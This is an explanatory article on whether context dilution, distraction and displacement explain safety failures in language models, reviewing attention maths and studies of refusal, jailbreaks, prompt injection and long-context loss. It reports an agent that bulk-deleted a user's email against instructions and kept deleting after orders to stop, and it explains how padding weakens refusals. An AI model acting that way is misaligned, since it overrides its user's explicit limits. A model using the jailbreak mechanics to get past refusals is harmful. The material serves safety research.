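# Context dilution and distraction as a cause of safety failures in language models

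## What does it mean for a safety cue to be drowned out?

Context dilution is a proposed explanation for some of the unsafe behaviour of large language models. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests and follow rules, but this training sometimes fails. A model that declines a harmful request sent by itself will sometimes fulfil the same request when it appears inside a much longer text. A model may also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page, or stop following its own rules late in a working session. According to the dilution hypothesis, these failures all happen because the *safety cue*, the part of the input that should trigger safe behaviour, loses influence as the amount of other text grows.

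Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, but to check with her before deleting any files. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. This agent's tools let it list folders, open files and delete them. It opens the server's logs, which contain about 40,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text (often whole words or parts of words). That is roughly 30,000 English words, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* that 100 tokens make about 75 words. The agent then deletes a folder without asking.

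One possibility is *dilution*. The condition is still in the input, word for word, but it now makes up only a dozen or so of 40,000 tokens, and its influence has shrunk with its share. If this is right, text of the same length on any other subject, such as cricket scores, would have weakened the condition's influence just as much as the logs did.

The cue may instead be drowned out by *distraction*, where particular text draws the model's processing to itself. Suppose the logs hold hundreds of warnings that the disk is nearly full, along with the records of a clean-up script that removes old folders every night. A page or two of these logs might be enough to make the agent ignore the condition, even though it would still have followed the condition after the same amount of unrelated text, such as cricket scores.

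In *displacement*, the condition is no longer in the context. This can happen through compaction, which agent software often uses to shorten a long history. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes how the application holds back the next message, has the model summarise the conversation so far, and continues from the summary alone. If the summary records the job and the progress but leaves out the condition, the agent never reads the condition again.

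An investigator can detect displacement by checking whether the condition is still in the input the model received. Dilution and distraction both leave it there, so telling them apart takes an experiment. The investigator can replace the logs with neutral text of equal length and see whether the agent still deletes without asking.

Displacement has already led an agent to delete a user's email against instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that during compaction "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent then deleted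 mail in bulk. Displacement explains less well why the deletions continued after Yue sent several orders to stop, which appear in Yue's screenshot, because these orders were short and only minutes old. The screenshot doesn't show whether they had reached the model's input by then.

A summary can easily lose conditions like Yue's, because it is meant to keep the task moving and the task can continue without them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them side constraints, meaning that removing one changes which actions are acceptable but not the goal of the task. Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where it is. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) points out that some agent frameworks don't compact the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation. A rule that the user typed, or that the agent loaded from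 a memory file, may not have this protection. The exemption prevents displacement by keeping a rule in the input, but dilution and distraction are still possible.

Researchers can easily disagree about why an agent broke a rule. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, attributes failures to attention dilution when the rule is still in context. Chen studies failures that look the same from outside, but attributes them to a summary that deleted the rule.

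### How a model reads its input

Everything a model can draw on while it writes a response must fit in its *context window*. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the system prompt, all messages, documents, tool definitions and tool results, and the response itself. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens. The 40,000 tokens of logs would fill four per cent of that, so dilution can occur when the window is nearly empty. Displacement can also occur before the window is full, because some practitioners trigger compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, as Chen notes.

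Inside the window, information passes between tokens by *attention*. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, around this operation. The model represents each token by vectors, which are lists of numbers. At the position where it is working, an attention head compares one vector (the query) with a vector for every token it may read (the keys). The comparisons give each token an *attention weight* between 0 and 1, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted sum,

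$$\text{output} = \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_n v_n,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of token $i$ and $v_i$ is a vector carrying that token's content. Many heads work side by side, and the model stacks many layers of them.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so when some tokens gain weight, others must lose it. If a head spread its weight evenly, a twelve-token condition would receive 4 per cent of it in a conversation of 300 tokens, but only about 0.03 per cent once the logs had brought the conversation to 40,300 tokens. Trained heads do not spread their weight evenly, and one that has learned to attend to instructions might still give the condition most of its weight. Anthropic writes of an "attention budget" that every new token depletes "by some amount". Whether dilution is a real hazard or negligible depends on the size of that amount.

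The same extra text could do different damage depending on whether it comes before or after the cue. In a language model of this kind, the encoding at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. The logs therefore cannot change how the model encoded a condition that came before them, only how much later positions draw on it. When a harmful request comes at the end of a long text, however, the model encodes the request partly from everything that precedes it.

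### Refusals, jailbreaks and planted instructions

For a chatbot the safety cue is often the harmful request itself. Developers fine-tune chat models, which means training them further on chosen examples, so that they obey benign requests and refuse harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how to find a trace of this training inside a model. As a model processes text, it holds an activation for each token at each layer: a long vector with the results of its computation so far. Average the activations over many harmful instructions, subtract the average over harmless ones, and the difference is a candidate for the *refusal direction*, $r$. Its strength in an activation $h$ is the projection

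$$R = h \cdot \hat{r},$$

with $\hat{r}$ standing for $r$ scaled to length 1. The direction earns its name by what it controls. Erasing it stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model decline even harmless requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several directions for different kinds of refusal, so the single-direction account is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, which means a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Extra text might therefore keep the model from recognising the harm, or it might weaken the step from recognition to refusal.

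A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to fulfil a request its developers trained it to refuse. In *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. The safety cue in that case is the user's real instruction. For both attacks, researchers report an *attack success rate*, the percentage of harmful requests or injected instructions that the model carries out.

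One obvious explanation of prompt injection doesn't involve attention. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. The agency, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". If that is the whole explanation, a model could give the user's instruction plenty of attention and still follow the planted one, because it has no reliable way to distinguish between them.

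A safety cue can also be drowned out when a text is checked by a *safety filter*, a separate model that operators often run to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The cue in this case is any harmful passage in the text. In long sessions, a model may gradually follow its initial instructions less closely, which researchers call *instruction drift*.

### A common cause, in two strengths

Parts of the common-cause idea already appear in the literature on jailbreaks. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) proposes that quite different jailbreak methods all work by lowering the attention a model gives to the harmful request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes "refusal dilution" in models that reason at length before they answer. On this account, tokens of harmful intent strengthen the refusal signal and benign tokens weaken it, until enough benign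 text brings the signal below the threshold for refusing.

A toy example shows how a gradual loss of attention could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Let $a$ be the share of attention that goes to the harmful request. Suppose the request contributes a refusal signal of 10 and benign text contributes 0, so the signal when the model answers is $R = 10a$, and suppose the model refuses whenever $R$ is above 2. As padding grows, $a$ can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the model still refuses, but it stops refusing when $a$ falls from 0.21 to 0.19. Real models combine many attention heads over many layers and may not have such a clean threshold.

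The common-cause hypothesis extends this reasoning from jailbreaks to filters, prompt injection and long sessions. Its strong form is that dilution causes most safety failures in language models. The weak form is only that dilution contributes to several kinds of failure, alongside other causes such as conflicts between a model's training goals.

The strong form has trouble explaining short attacks. One of the methods that Hu and colleagues examine adds only 60 tokens to the request, which is too few to dilute it much. If attention to the request still collapses, the added text must be drawing attention by its content, which is distraction. Stretching "dilution" to cover such cases would leave a hypothesis that no longer predicts anything about length. The weak form is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with "contributes". It becomes testable only if it includes the prediction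 that reducing dilution, with everything else held constant, makes failures measurably rarer.

Whether these failures share a cause matters to developers, who now tend to treat each one separately, for example with more refusal training against jailbreaks or a filter for harmful text. Refusal training can also make a model decline harmless requests. If most of the failures had one cause, a method that kept a model's attention on its safety cues might reduce them together, perhaps including attacks that nobody has devised yet. If that diagnosis were wrong, the method could fail or do harm. Better attention would not have saved Yue's emails once the instruction was missing from the summary. It could also make prompt injection worse if the model paid more attention to everything that resembles an instruction, including planted ones.

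### Five predictions

The hypothesis leads to five testable predictions, most of which involve *padding*, which is text that an experimenter adds around a safety cue to lengthen the input. The strong form of the hypothesis requires all five to hold across most kinds of failure, while the weak form requires them to hold in only several kinds.

1. Neutral padding lowers safe behaviour. If volume alone does the harm, text with no bearing on the request should make a model refuse less or break its rules more. Should only padding on certain subjects have this effect, the cause is distraction. Neutral text is harder to come by than it sounds, since a puzzle invites solving and a string of random characters may strike a model as an attack, so a convincing test needs several kinds of filler.

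2. The cue's share of the input matters more than total length. A cue of 12 tokens in an input of 1,200 and a cue of 120 tokens in an input of 12,000 both make up one per cent. Dilution predicts about the same level of safety for both. If models simply handle long inputs badly, the longer input should fare worse. Distance is a complication here, because padding placed after a cue also moves it further from the point where the model is writing. An experimenter has to vary position separately.

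3. Safety falls faster than general ability. This does not follow from dilution alone, which should weaken the task along with the rule. The agent's case suggests why the rule might go first: the job keeps coming up in the logs and in the agent's own notes, whereas the engineer stated the condition once. For jailbreaks the prediction is close to a requirement. A model has to take in a harmful request well enough to answer it, and a request that had faded altogether would get a confused reply, which is harmless. So dilution can explain a jailbreak only if the refusal signal drops below its threshold while the content of the request still gets through. Where safety and ability decline in step, there is no special safety failure to explain, only a general weakness with long inputs.

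4. Attention to the cue falls before behaviour changes. In the toy example most of the loss happens while the model is still refusing. An experimenter who lengthens the padding in small steps should therefore see attention weights on the cue decline at lengths where behaviour is still safe. If refusals fail first, or fail while attention holds steady, something else is responsible.

5. Restoring attention to the cue restores safe behaviour. Attention might fall merely as a by-product, because the model is on its way to complying for some other reason. The way to find out is to raise the attention weights on the cue inside the model, leaving the text exactly as it was, and see whether the refusals or the rule-following come back. Repeating the rule at the end of the input is a weaker test, since repetition also gives the cue more tokens and a more recent position. And where the cue has been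 displaced, raising attention weights can do nothing, because the input no longer holds any tokens of the cue to receive them.

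## Why would extra text weaken the influence of what matters?

The case for dilution starts from the formula that turns an attention head's comparisons into weights. Each comparison gives a token a score, which is higher for a better match. Softmax then raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}.$$

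The top of the fraction depends only on token $i$. The bottom gains a positive term with every token in the input, so adding a token always reduces the weight of the others, even if it has nothing to do with them. The size of the reduction depends on the added token's score.

### The weight of a single cue

Suppose the safety cue is one token, and its score exceeds the scores of $N$ other tokens, all equal, by $D$. Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The others can therefore count as scoring 0 and the cue as scoring $D$, which makes the cue's weight

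$$w = \frac{e^D}{e^D + N}.$$

With $D = 5$, $e^D$ is about 148, so the cue counts as much as about 148 ordinary tokens. Its weight is about 0.60 among 100 ordinary tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000.

Solving for $D$ shows what it would take to prevent this:

$$D = \ln N + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

If $w$ stays the same, so does the second term, so $D$ has to grow by $\ln 10$ (about 2.3) each time $N$ grows tenfold. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 tokens, the cue would need a lead of 9.6 instead of 5. The softmax formula doesn't make the lead grow with input length.

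If the cue has $k$ tokens, each with the same lead, their combined weight is $ke^D/(ke^D + N)$. Multiplying both $k$ and $N$ by ten leaves this weight unchanged, so dilution predicts that a cue's influence depends on its share of the input rather than on total length. The engineer's condition about deleting files is twelve tokens long. A head that gave it a lead of 5 would put 86 per cent of its weight on it in a conversation of 300 tokens, and about 4 per cent once the logs had brought the conversation to 40,300. Even that 4 per cent is well over a hundred times what the condition would get if the head spread its weight evenly.

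The same formula covers distraction. If 10 of the 100 other tokens in the earlier example score 4 instead of 0, each counts as much as $e^4$, or about 55, neutral tokens, and the cue's weight falls from 0.60 to about 0.19. The input is the same length as before. Lowering the weight as much with neutral tokens would take more than 500 additional ones. A jailbreak that adds only 60 tokens could work through attention in this way. A cue competing with only 60 neutral tokens would have a weight of 0.71, but if those tokens scored 4, its weight would be 0.04.

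### What a lower temperature does

Softmax divides every score by an adjustable setting called the temperature before taking exponentials. Halving this temperature doubles every difference between scores, so a lead of 5 becomes a lead of 10. (The temperature that chatbot users can sometimes set affects the choice of the next word, not attention.) The table shows the effect of changing the softmax temperature on a cue that scores 5.

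| Other tokens in the input | Cue's weight | Cue's weight at half the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that score 0 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 that score 0 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 that score 0 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 90 that score 0 and 10 that score 4 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 99 that score 0 and 1 that scores 6 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

A lower temperature undoes most of the dilution here, but it helps less when other tokens score nearly as high as the cue. If even one token outscores the cue, lowering the temperature makes things worse. At a temperature of zero, the head would give all its weight to the highest-scoring token and none to a cue in second place. Sharper attention therefore helps a safety cue only if the head already scores the cue highest.

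### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention dispersion, the flattening of attention weights as the number of tokens grows, is unavoidable under one assumption. The assumption is that all scores stay between two fixed bounds, however long the input becomes. If the bounds are $\delta$ apart and the temperature is 1, every token's weight in an input of $n$ tokens satisfies

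$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha_i \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

A token's weight reaches its upper limit when it has the highest possible score and every other token has the lowest. Even then, its weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Veličković and colleagues also showed that the assumption of bounded scores holds for ordinary transformers, because their vocabulary is finite and their layers are continuous functions. Given enough tokens, every head that attends to the whole input therefore gives each token only a negligible share of its weight.

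They also trained a small network with a single attention head to pick out the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report its category. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time on sets of 16, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature when attention looked too flat raised accuracy only to 57.7 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 14.0 per cent on sets of 16,384. One reason the gains were small, which matches the bottom row of the table, is that in large sets the wrong item sometimes gets the highest attention score.

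None of this proves that instructions lose their influence on a chatbot at 40,000 tokens. The lemma's upper limit on a weight is $e^\delta/n$, which rules nothing out until $n$ exceeds $e^\delta$. When the researchers fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, the gap $\delta$ between highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 across its heads. A head with that gap could give no token in the file more than about 7 per cent of its weight. The widest gap they found in the model was 14.8, for which the lemma rules nothing out until the input passes 2.6 million tokens. In the larger Gemma 7B the widest gap was 32.7, which raises that threshold above 100 trillion tokens. Whether a safety cue disperses at ordinary lengths depends on which heads carry it and how sharply they score it, which has to be measured. The network in the experiment was also trained on no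 more than 16 items at a time, whereas developers train current models on long texts.

### Keeping attention sharp as inputs grow

Since the lead a cue needs grows with the logarithm of the input's length, one remedy is to multiply all scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, found this rule by letting a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers followed a logarithmic curve. With a multiplier of $s \ln n$, a token keeps nearly all the weight at any length if its lead over the runner-up exceeds $1/s$. In his example, $s$ is 0.43, so a lead of about 2.3 is enough. The model trained with this multiplier could find a key fact in inputs up to about ten times longer than those it was trained on. Existing models gained less when he changed their softmax after training.

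Length scaling protects a cue from distraction only if the cue's lead is large enough. A cue that scores 5 among rivals that score 4 has a lead of only 1, so length scaling would not keep them from crowding it out if their number grew with the input. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) derived exactly how the right amount of sharpening depends on the number of competitors that score close to the top. Too little sharpening leaves the leading tokens mixed together, and too much collapses attention onto very few tokens. Their result explains why earlier theories recommended multipliers that grow at different rates, from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) found that a constant multiplier improved retrieval in long texts and that one that grew with length improved it further.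 A single multiplier for the whole model may still be too crude, since heads do different jobs, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for scaling each head separately.

Sparse attention gives some tokens no weight at all. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replaced softmax with a function that computes a threshold for each query and assigns exactly zero to every token that scores below it. Adding more of these low-scoring tokens leaves the cue's weight unchanged, whereas with softmax any added token reduces it. They trained a small model on a recall task with inputs of 64 tokens, and it answered correctly 95.3 per cent of the time on inputs of 65,000 tokens. However, the threshold may also exclude a safety cue. A cue that scores just below it would have no direct influence through that attention head, while softmax would have left it a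 little.

A model can also keep its attention concentrated and still miss the text that matters. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 345 million parameters trained on inputs of 8,000 tokens. In a model with ordinary full attention, attention entropy, which rises as a head spreads its weight more widely, changed by 2.6 units between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. Logarithmic scaling halved that change, and in two sparse designs it was only 0.2 and 0.3. One sparse design could still find a single hidden fact 99 per cent of the time at 512,000 tokens. The other's success rate fell from 89 per cent at 8,000 tokens to 25 per cent at 32,000, because its selection step stopped ranking the right block of text first.

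### A test with a million tokens

The most detailed evidence for dispersion in a working model comes from document search. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read 256 documents and identify the one that answers a query. They then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. On web-search queries, its accuracy fell from 95.8 per cent with 500 documents to 0.2 per cent with 10,000.

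The share of one layer's attention output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. Later layers therefore still received a substantial signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33 per cent of queries, but the model named it for only 18.8 per cent.

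Length alone explains less than half of the collapse that Gollapudi and colleagues attribute to dispersion, according to their own measurements. In the formula for a single cue, the logarithm of the odds $w/(1-w)$ is $D - \ln N$. For the heads that do the searching, this quantity fell by 7.94 as the collection grew twentyfold. The growth in $N$ accounts for $\ln 20$, or 3.00, of that fall, which is a 20-fold cut in the odds. The other 4.94 came from a drop in the right document's lead, $D$, which cut the odds by a further factor of about 140.

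The lead may have shrunk partly because of distraction, since the larger collections held more documents that the researchers had picked for their resemblance to the right one. But the right document's own score fell too. Documents in this design cannot attend to one another, so extra documents could have lowered that score only by changing the query as it passed through earlier layers. Dispersion in those layers could have made the query vaguer, which would have lowered the right document's score. If so, dilution compounds from layer to layer, and a formula for one head understates it.

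The search also became harder. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately and so has no attention to spread across them, fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent accuracy on the same test. Dispersion is needed to explain only the remaining gap, between 20.2 and 0.2 per cent, and there is good evidence that it does. When the researchers had the model shortlist 256 documents halfway through its layers and ignore the rest, its accuracy with 10,000 documents rose to 18.8 per cent, and adding logarithmic scaling raised it to 20.0. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent, though nobody outside Google can check whether its attention dispersed in the same way.

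### How quickly a prompt fades

A safety rule usually appears at the start of a conversation, so it has to keep influencing the model as more text follows. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how much of a prompt's influence remains after a given amount of further text. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same passage of human-written text, and compared the model's hidden states (its internal activations) along that passage. Because the later text is identical, any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts.

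The difference shrank roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7, so a tenfold increase in $t$ reduced the difference to between a fifth and just over a quarter of its earlier size. If attention heads spread their weight evenly, the prompt's share would shrink with an exponent of 1, so the difference faded more slowly in these models than simple dilution would predict. In one model, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as the difference between two sentences that varied by a single word.

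The prompt's influence faded more slowly still in untrained networks with random weights, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5. This is because later tokens can attend both to the prompt itself and to intermediate tokens that have already absorbed something from it. Xiang calls this indirect route relay. In an untrained network, relay carries nearly all of the late difference and barely fades, but it weakens early in training.

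The content of the later text also mattered. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuation, the prompt's influence on the last layer of the largest Pythia model faded more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.53 instead of 0.52 to 0.62. Length and vocabulary were the same, so the rate cannot depend only on the amount of text. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that coherent text gives the model more useful material to attend to and so distracts it from the prompt faster.

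Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference at the final layer:

$$\text{difference} \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

where $P$ is the length of the longer prompt, $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model's weights. The proof assumes bounded attention scores, as the dispersion lemma does, and also that activations never come too close to zero before the model rescales them. For large $t$ the $t$ in the denominator wins, so the prompt's influence on the next token must vanish if the text in between is held fixed.

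As Xiang admits, the theorem's limit is uninformative at every length in the experiments, because it applies only when $t$ far exceeds $Pe^\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the spread of scores. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, the typical spread was 17 to 18, so this threshold is hundreds of millions of tokens even for a 28-token prompt. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents. These exponents also come from small models (160 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and at most about 2,000 tokens of text, and none of the models had the chat training that teaches a model to follow a system prompt. The decay mostly disappeared when Xiang boosted attention to the prompt, which supports dilution as its cause in these models.

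Fixing the later text prevents a prompt from influencing the model through the model's own writing. When the models wrote freely, the language of the prompt could still be identified from their text alone after 512 tokens, with 81 to 84 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that has started in French continues in French because its own earlier sentences are French. A rule such as "check before deleting any files" is not reinforced in this way, because it does not affect the text until a deletion comes up.

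### Why a small weight can still be enough

A cue with an attention weight of 0.015 can still matter, because a head's output also depends on the tokens' value vectors. If the cue is the only token that contributes in some direction, such as the refusal direction, then the output in that direction comes entirely from the cue, however small that output is. Later steps can then enlarge it. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes transformers built by hand for simple tasks, including telling whether a string of bits begins with a 1. As the strings grew longer, the outputs drifted towards equal probability for both answers. Adding exact layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed size, stopped the drift completely. With the small constant that engineers usually add to avoid dividing by zero, the drift slowed but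 continued.

Rescaling also enlarges the other tokens' contributions, so the cue has to stand out against them. Suppose that each of $N$ neutral tokens pushes the output randomly up or down, with the same typical strength as the cue before weighting. These pushes largely cancel, and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The cue's signal is then $e^D/\sqrt{N}$ times as large as the noise. With a lead of 5, this ratio is about 15 among 100 tokens and 1.5 among 10,000. The cue's weight falls by a factor of 41 but the ratio falls only by a factor of 10, and a signal 1.5 times the noise is still somewhat useful. The model can also combine many heads. The search model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained has 448, and a low average across them could hide one that still gives the cue most of its weight.

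The other tokens' effects don't cancel out when they all push the same way. If each token pushed the model towards a helpful answer as strongly as the cue pushed it towards refusal, 149 of them would be enough to outweigh the cue with the same lead of 5.

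## How much does irrelevant text harm models on ordinary tasks?

Extra text makes language models worse at arithmetic, question answering and programming. These losses are the baseline for testing whether safety declines faster than general ability.

### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school arithmetic problems and added an irrelevant sentence to each, such as one about how far somebody rides to the bus station. Reasoning step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0 per cent of the original problems but only 72.4 per cent of the altered ones. For only 6 per cent of the problems, it solved every altered version.

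Adding a single irrelevant sentence harmed accuracy through distraction, since one sentence is too short to dilute a problem much and its content made a large difference. Accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent when the sentence was on the problem's own topic, compared with 80.7 per cent when it was on another topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence reused a name from the problem (68.3 per cent) than when it used a new name (76.6 per cent).

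The fall from 95.0 per cent probably overstates the effect of irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, and on an unselected set the same step-by-step method scored about 60 per cent. The model may have solved some of the selected problems so unreliably that any change of wording would have made it fail. The gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences is more reliable evidence, because both kinds were added to the same problems.

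The model could usually still solve the altered problems. When it made 20 attempts at each, at least one attempt was right for 99.7 per cent of the problems, and the most common answer was right for 88.1 per cent.

### Where the answer stands

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.7 per cent of the time when the useful passage came first. Accuracy fell to 54.1 per cent when that passage came tenth and was 63.1 per cent when it came last. The model scored 56.0 per cent with no passages, so providing them did not help when the useful one was in the middle.

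Simple dilution can't explain this curve, since the useful passage makes up the same share of the input wherever it stands. Changing the share lowered accuracy less than changing the position did. With the useful passage first, going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy only from 76.9 to 73.4 per cent. Going from the useful passage alone to 10 passages had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 88.6 to 76.9 per cent. The added passages were those that a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question, and all the models did better when Liu and colleagues used random passages instead.

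*Found in the Middle* (2024) connects the curve to a positional bias in attention. The model it tested strongly favored whichever document came first, and correcting its attention for position let it use documents in the middle. Not every study finds the same curve. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally preferred the most recent text. In long inputs, they often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the start. This result is more worrying for system prompts, which come at the start.

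### Text that resembles the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, ignore irrelevant material. They used eleven sets of tasks and presented each task in four conditions: by itself, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a look-alike, a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows some of the scores for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro.

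| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Questions spanning several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
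| Questions about self-preservation | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |

Look-alikes lowered scores the most on average, but in mathematics they were no worse than unrelated text. On the self-preservation questions, which test whether a model expresses a drive to survive, a random chat lowered the score by 31 points and a look-alike by only 2. Which text distracts a model seems to depend on the task, so an ability test may not predict which padding would affect the model's safety.

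Two of the paper's stronger claims need correcting. Lee and colleagues cite the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on social bias as evidence that random text can misalign a model, but in their results the 60.5 came from look-alikes. With random documents, the score was 90.0. They also report that a small DeepSeek model's average score fell by 80.6 per cent. That average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and most of the fall comes from one tool-use task on which the model went from 10.2 to 0.8. The arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores falls by about 45 per cent.

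There is evidence for distraction beyond those two numbers. Lee and colleagues grouped added texts by their similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not produce longer outputs. In a separate test on simple arithmetic, a small Qwen model gave much more attention to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with distraction, but a model that has already gone wrong for another reason might also keep returning to the irrelevant text.

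An agent with a retriever and a calculator outperformed the same model without tools on clean inputs, but did worse than it with any of the three kinds of added text. The agent could carry a mistaken idea from irrelevant text into later steps and fetch more irrelevant text as a result. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) also found little relation between how well a model reasons and how well it withstands noise as a tool-using agent. Reasoning models often invented information that made the noise seem to fit. The paper attributes this to training data from which developers have removed all noise.

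If that is right, training on noisier data should help, and to some extent it does. Lee and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model both for answering correctly and for picking out the helpful information in a noisy input. Its average score on inputs containing look-alikes rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5.

### Length with nothing to distract

Under the dilution account, even blank text should do harm. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the facts and the question, then put padding between them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, could still find and recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 per cent.

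That padding consisted of essays, which might distract the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. The losses were generally smaller, but at 30,000 spaces Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list of 50 still dropped by 48 per cent.

Du and colleagues then blocked the models from attending to the padding. Blocked tokens get no attention weight, so they can't dilute the facts or distract from them. Yet with 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 per cent on the adding task and from 86.1 to 66.5 per cent on school arithmetic. Distance was the only remaining cause, because the question still came 30,000 positions after the facts. They relate this to earlier evidence that training biases models towards certain positions.

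This experiment is awkward for the dilution hypothesis, because it shows that the distance padding adds can cause large losses without any dilution.

Another version of the experiment gives dilution more support. Du and colleagues put all the spaces before the facts, so that the question followed the facts directly. Llama's performance still fell by up to 20 per cent, and that of Mistral, another small open model, by up to 17. Dilution is a natural explanation, because the distance between facts and question had not changed but the spaces could still take attention weight. The drop may also have come from the oddity of the input, since training data rarely contains 30,000 consecutive spaces.

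Larger commercial models lost less. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o still scored 100 per cent on the adding task, and it lost 1 point on multiple-choice questions and 7 on school arithmetic. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school arithmetic. If dilution were a general law of attention, it should have hurt these models more, unless their attention heads score the relevant text so far above the padding that dilution is negligible at this length.

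The small models had also kept their ability to solve the problems. When Mistral copied the relevant facts out of 26,250 tokens of essays and then answered from the copy alone, its score on school arithmetic rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent.

### Longer collections of documents

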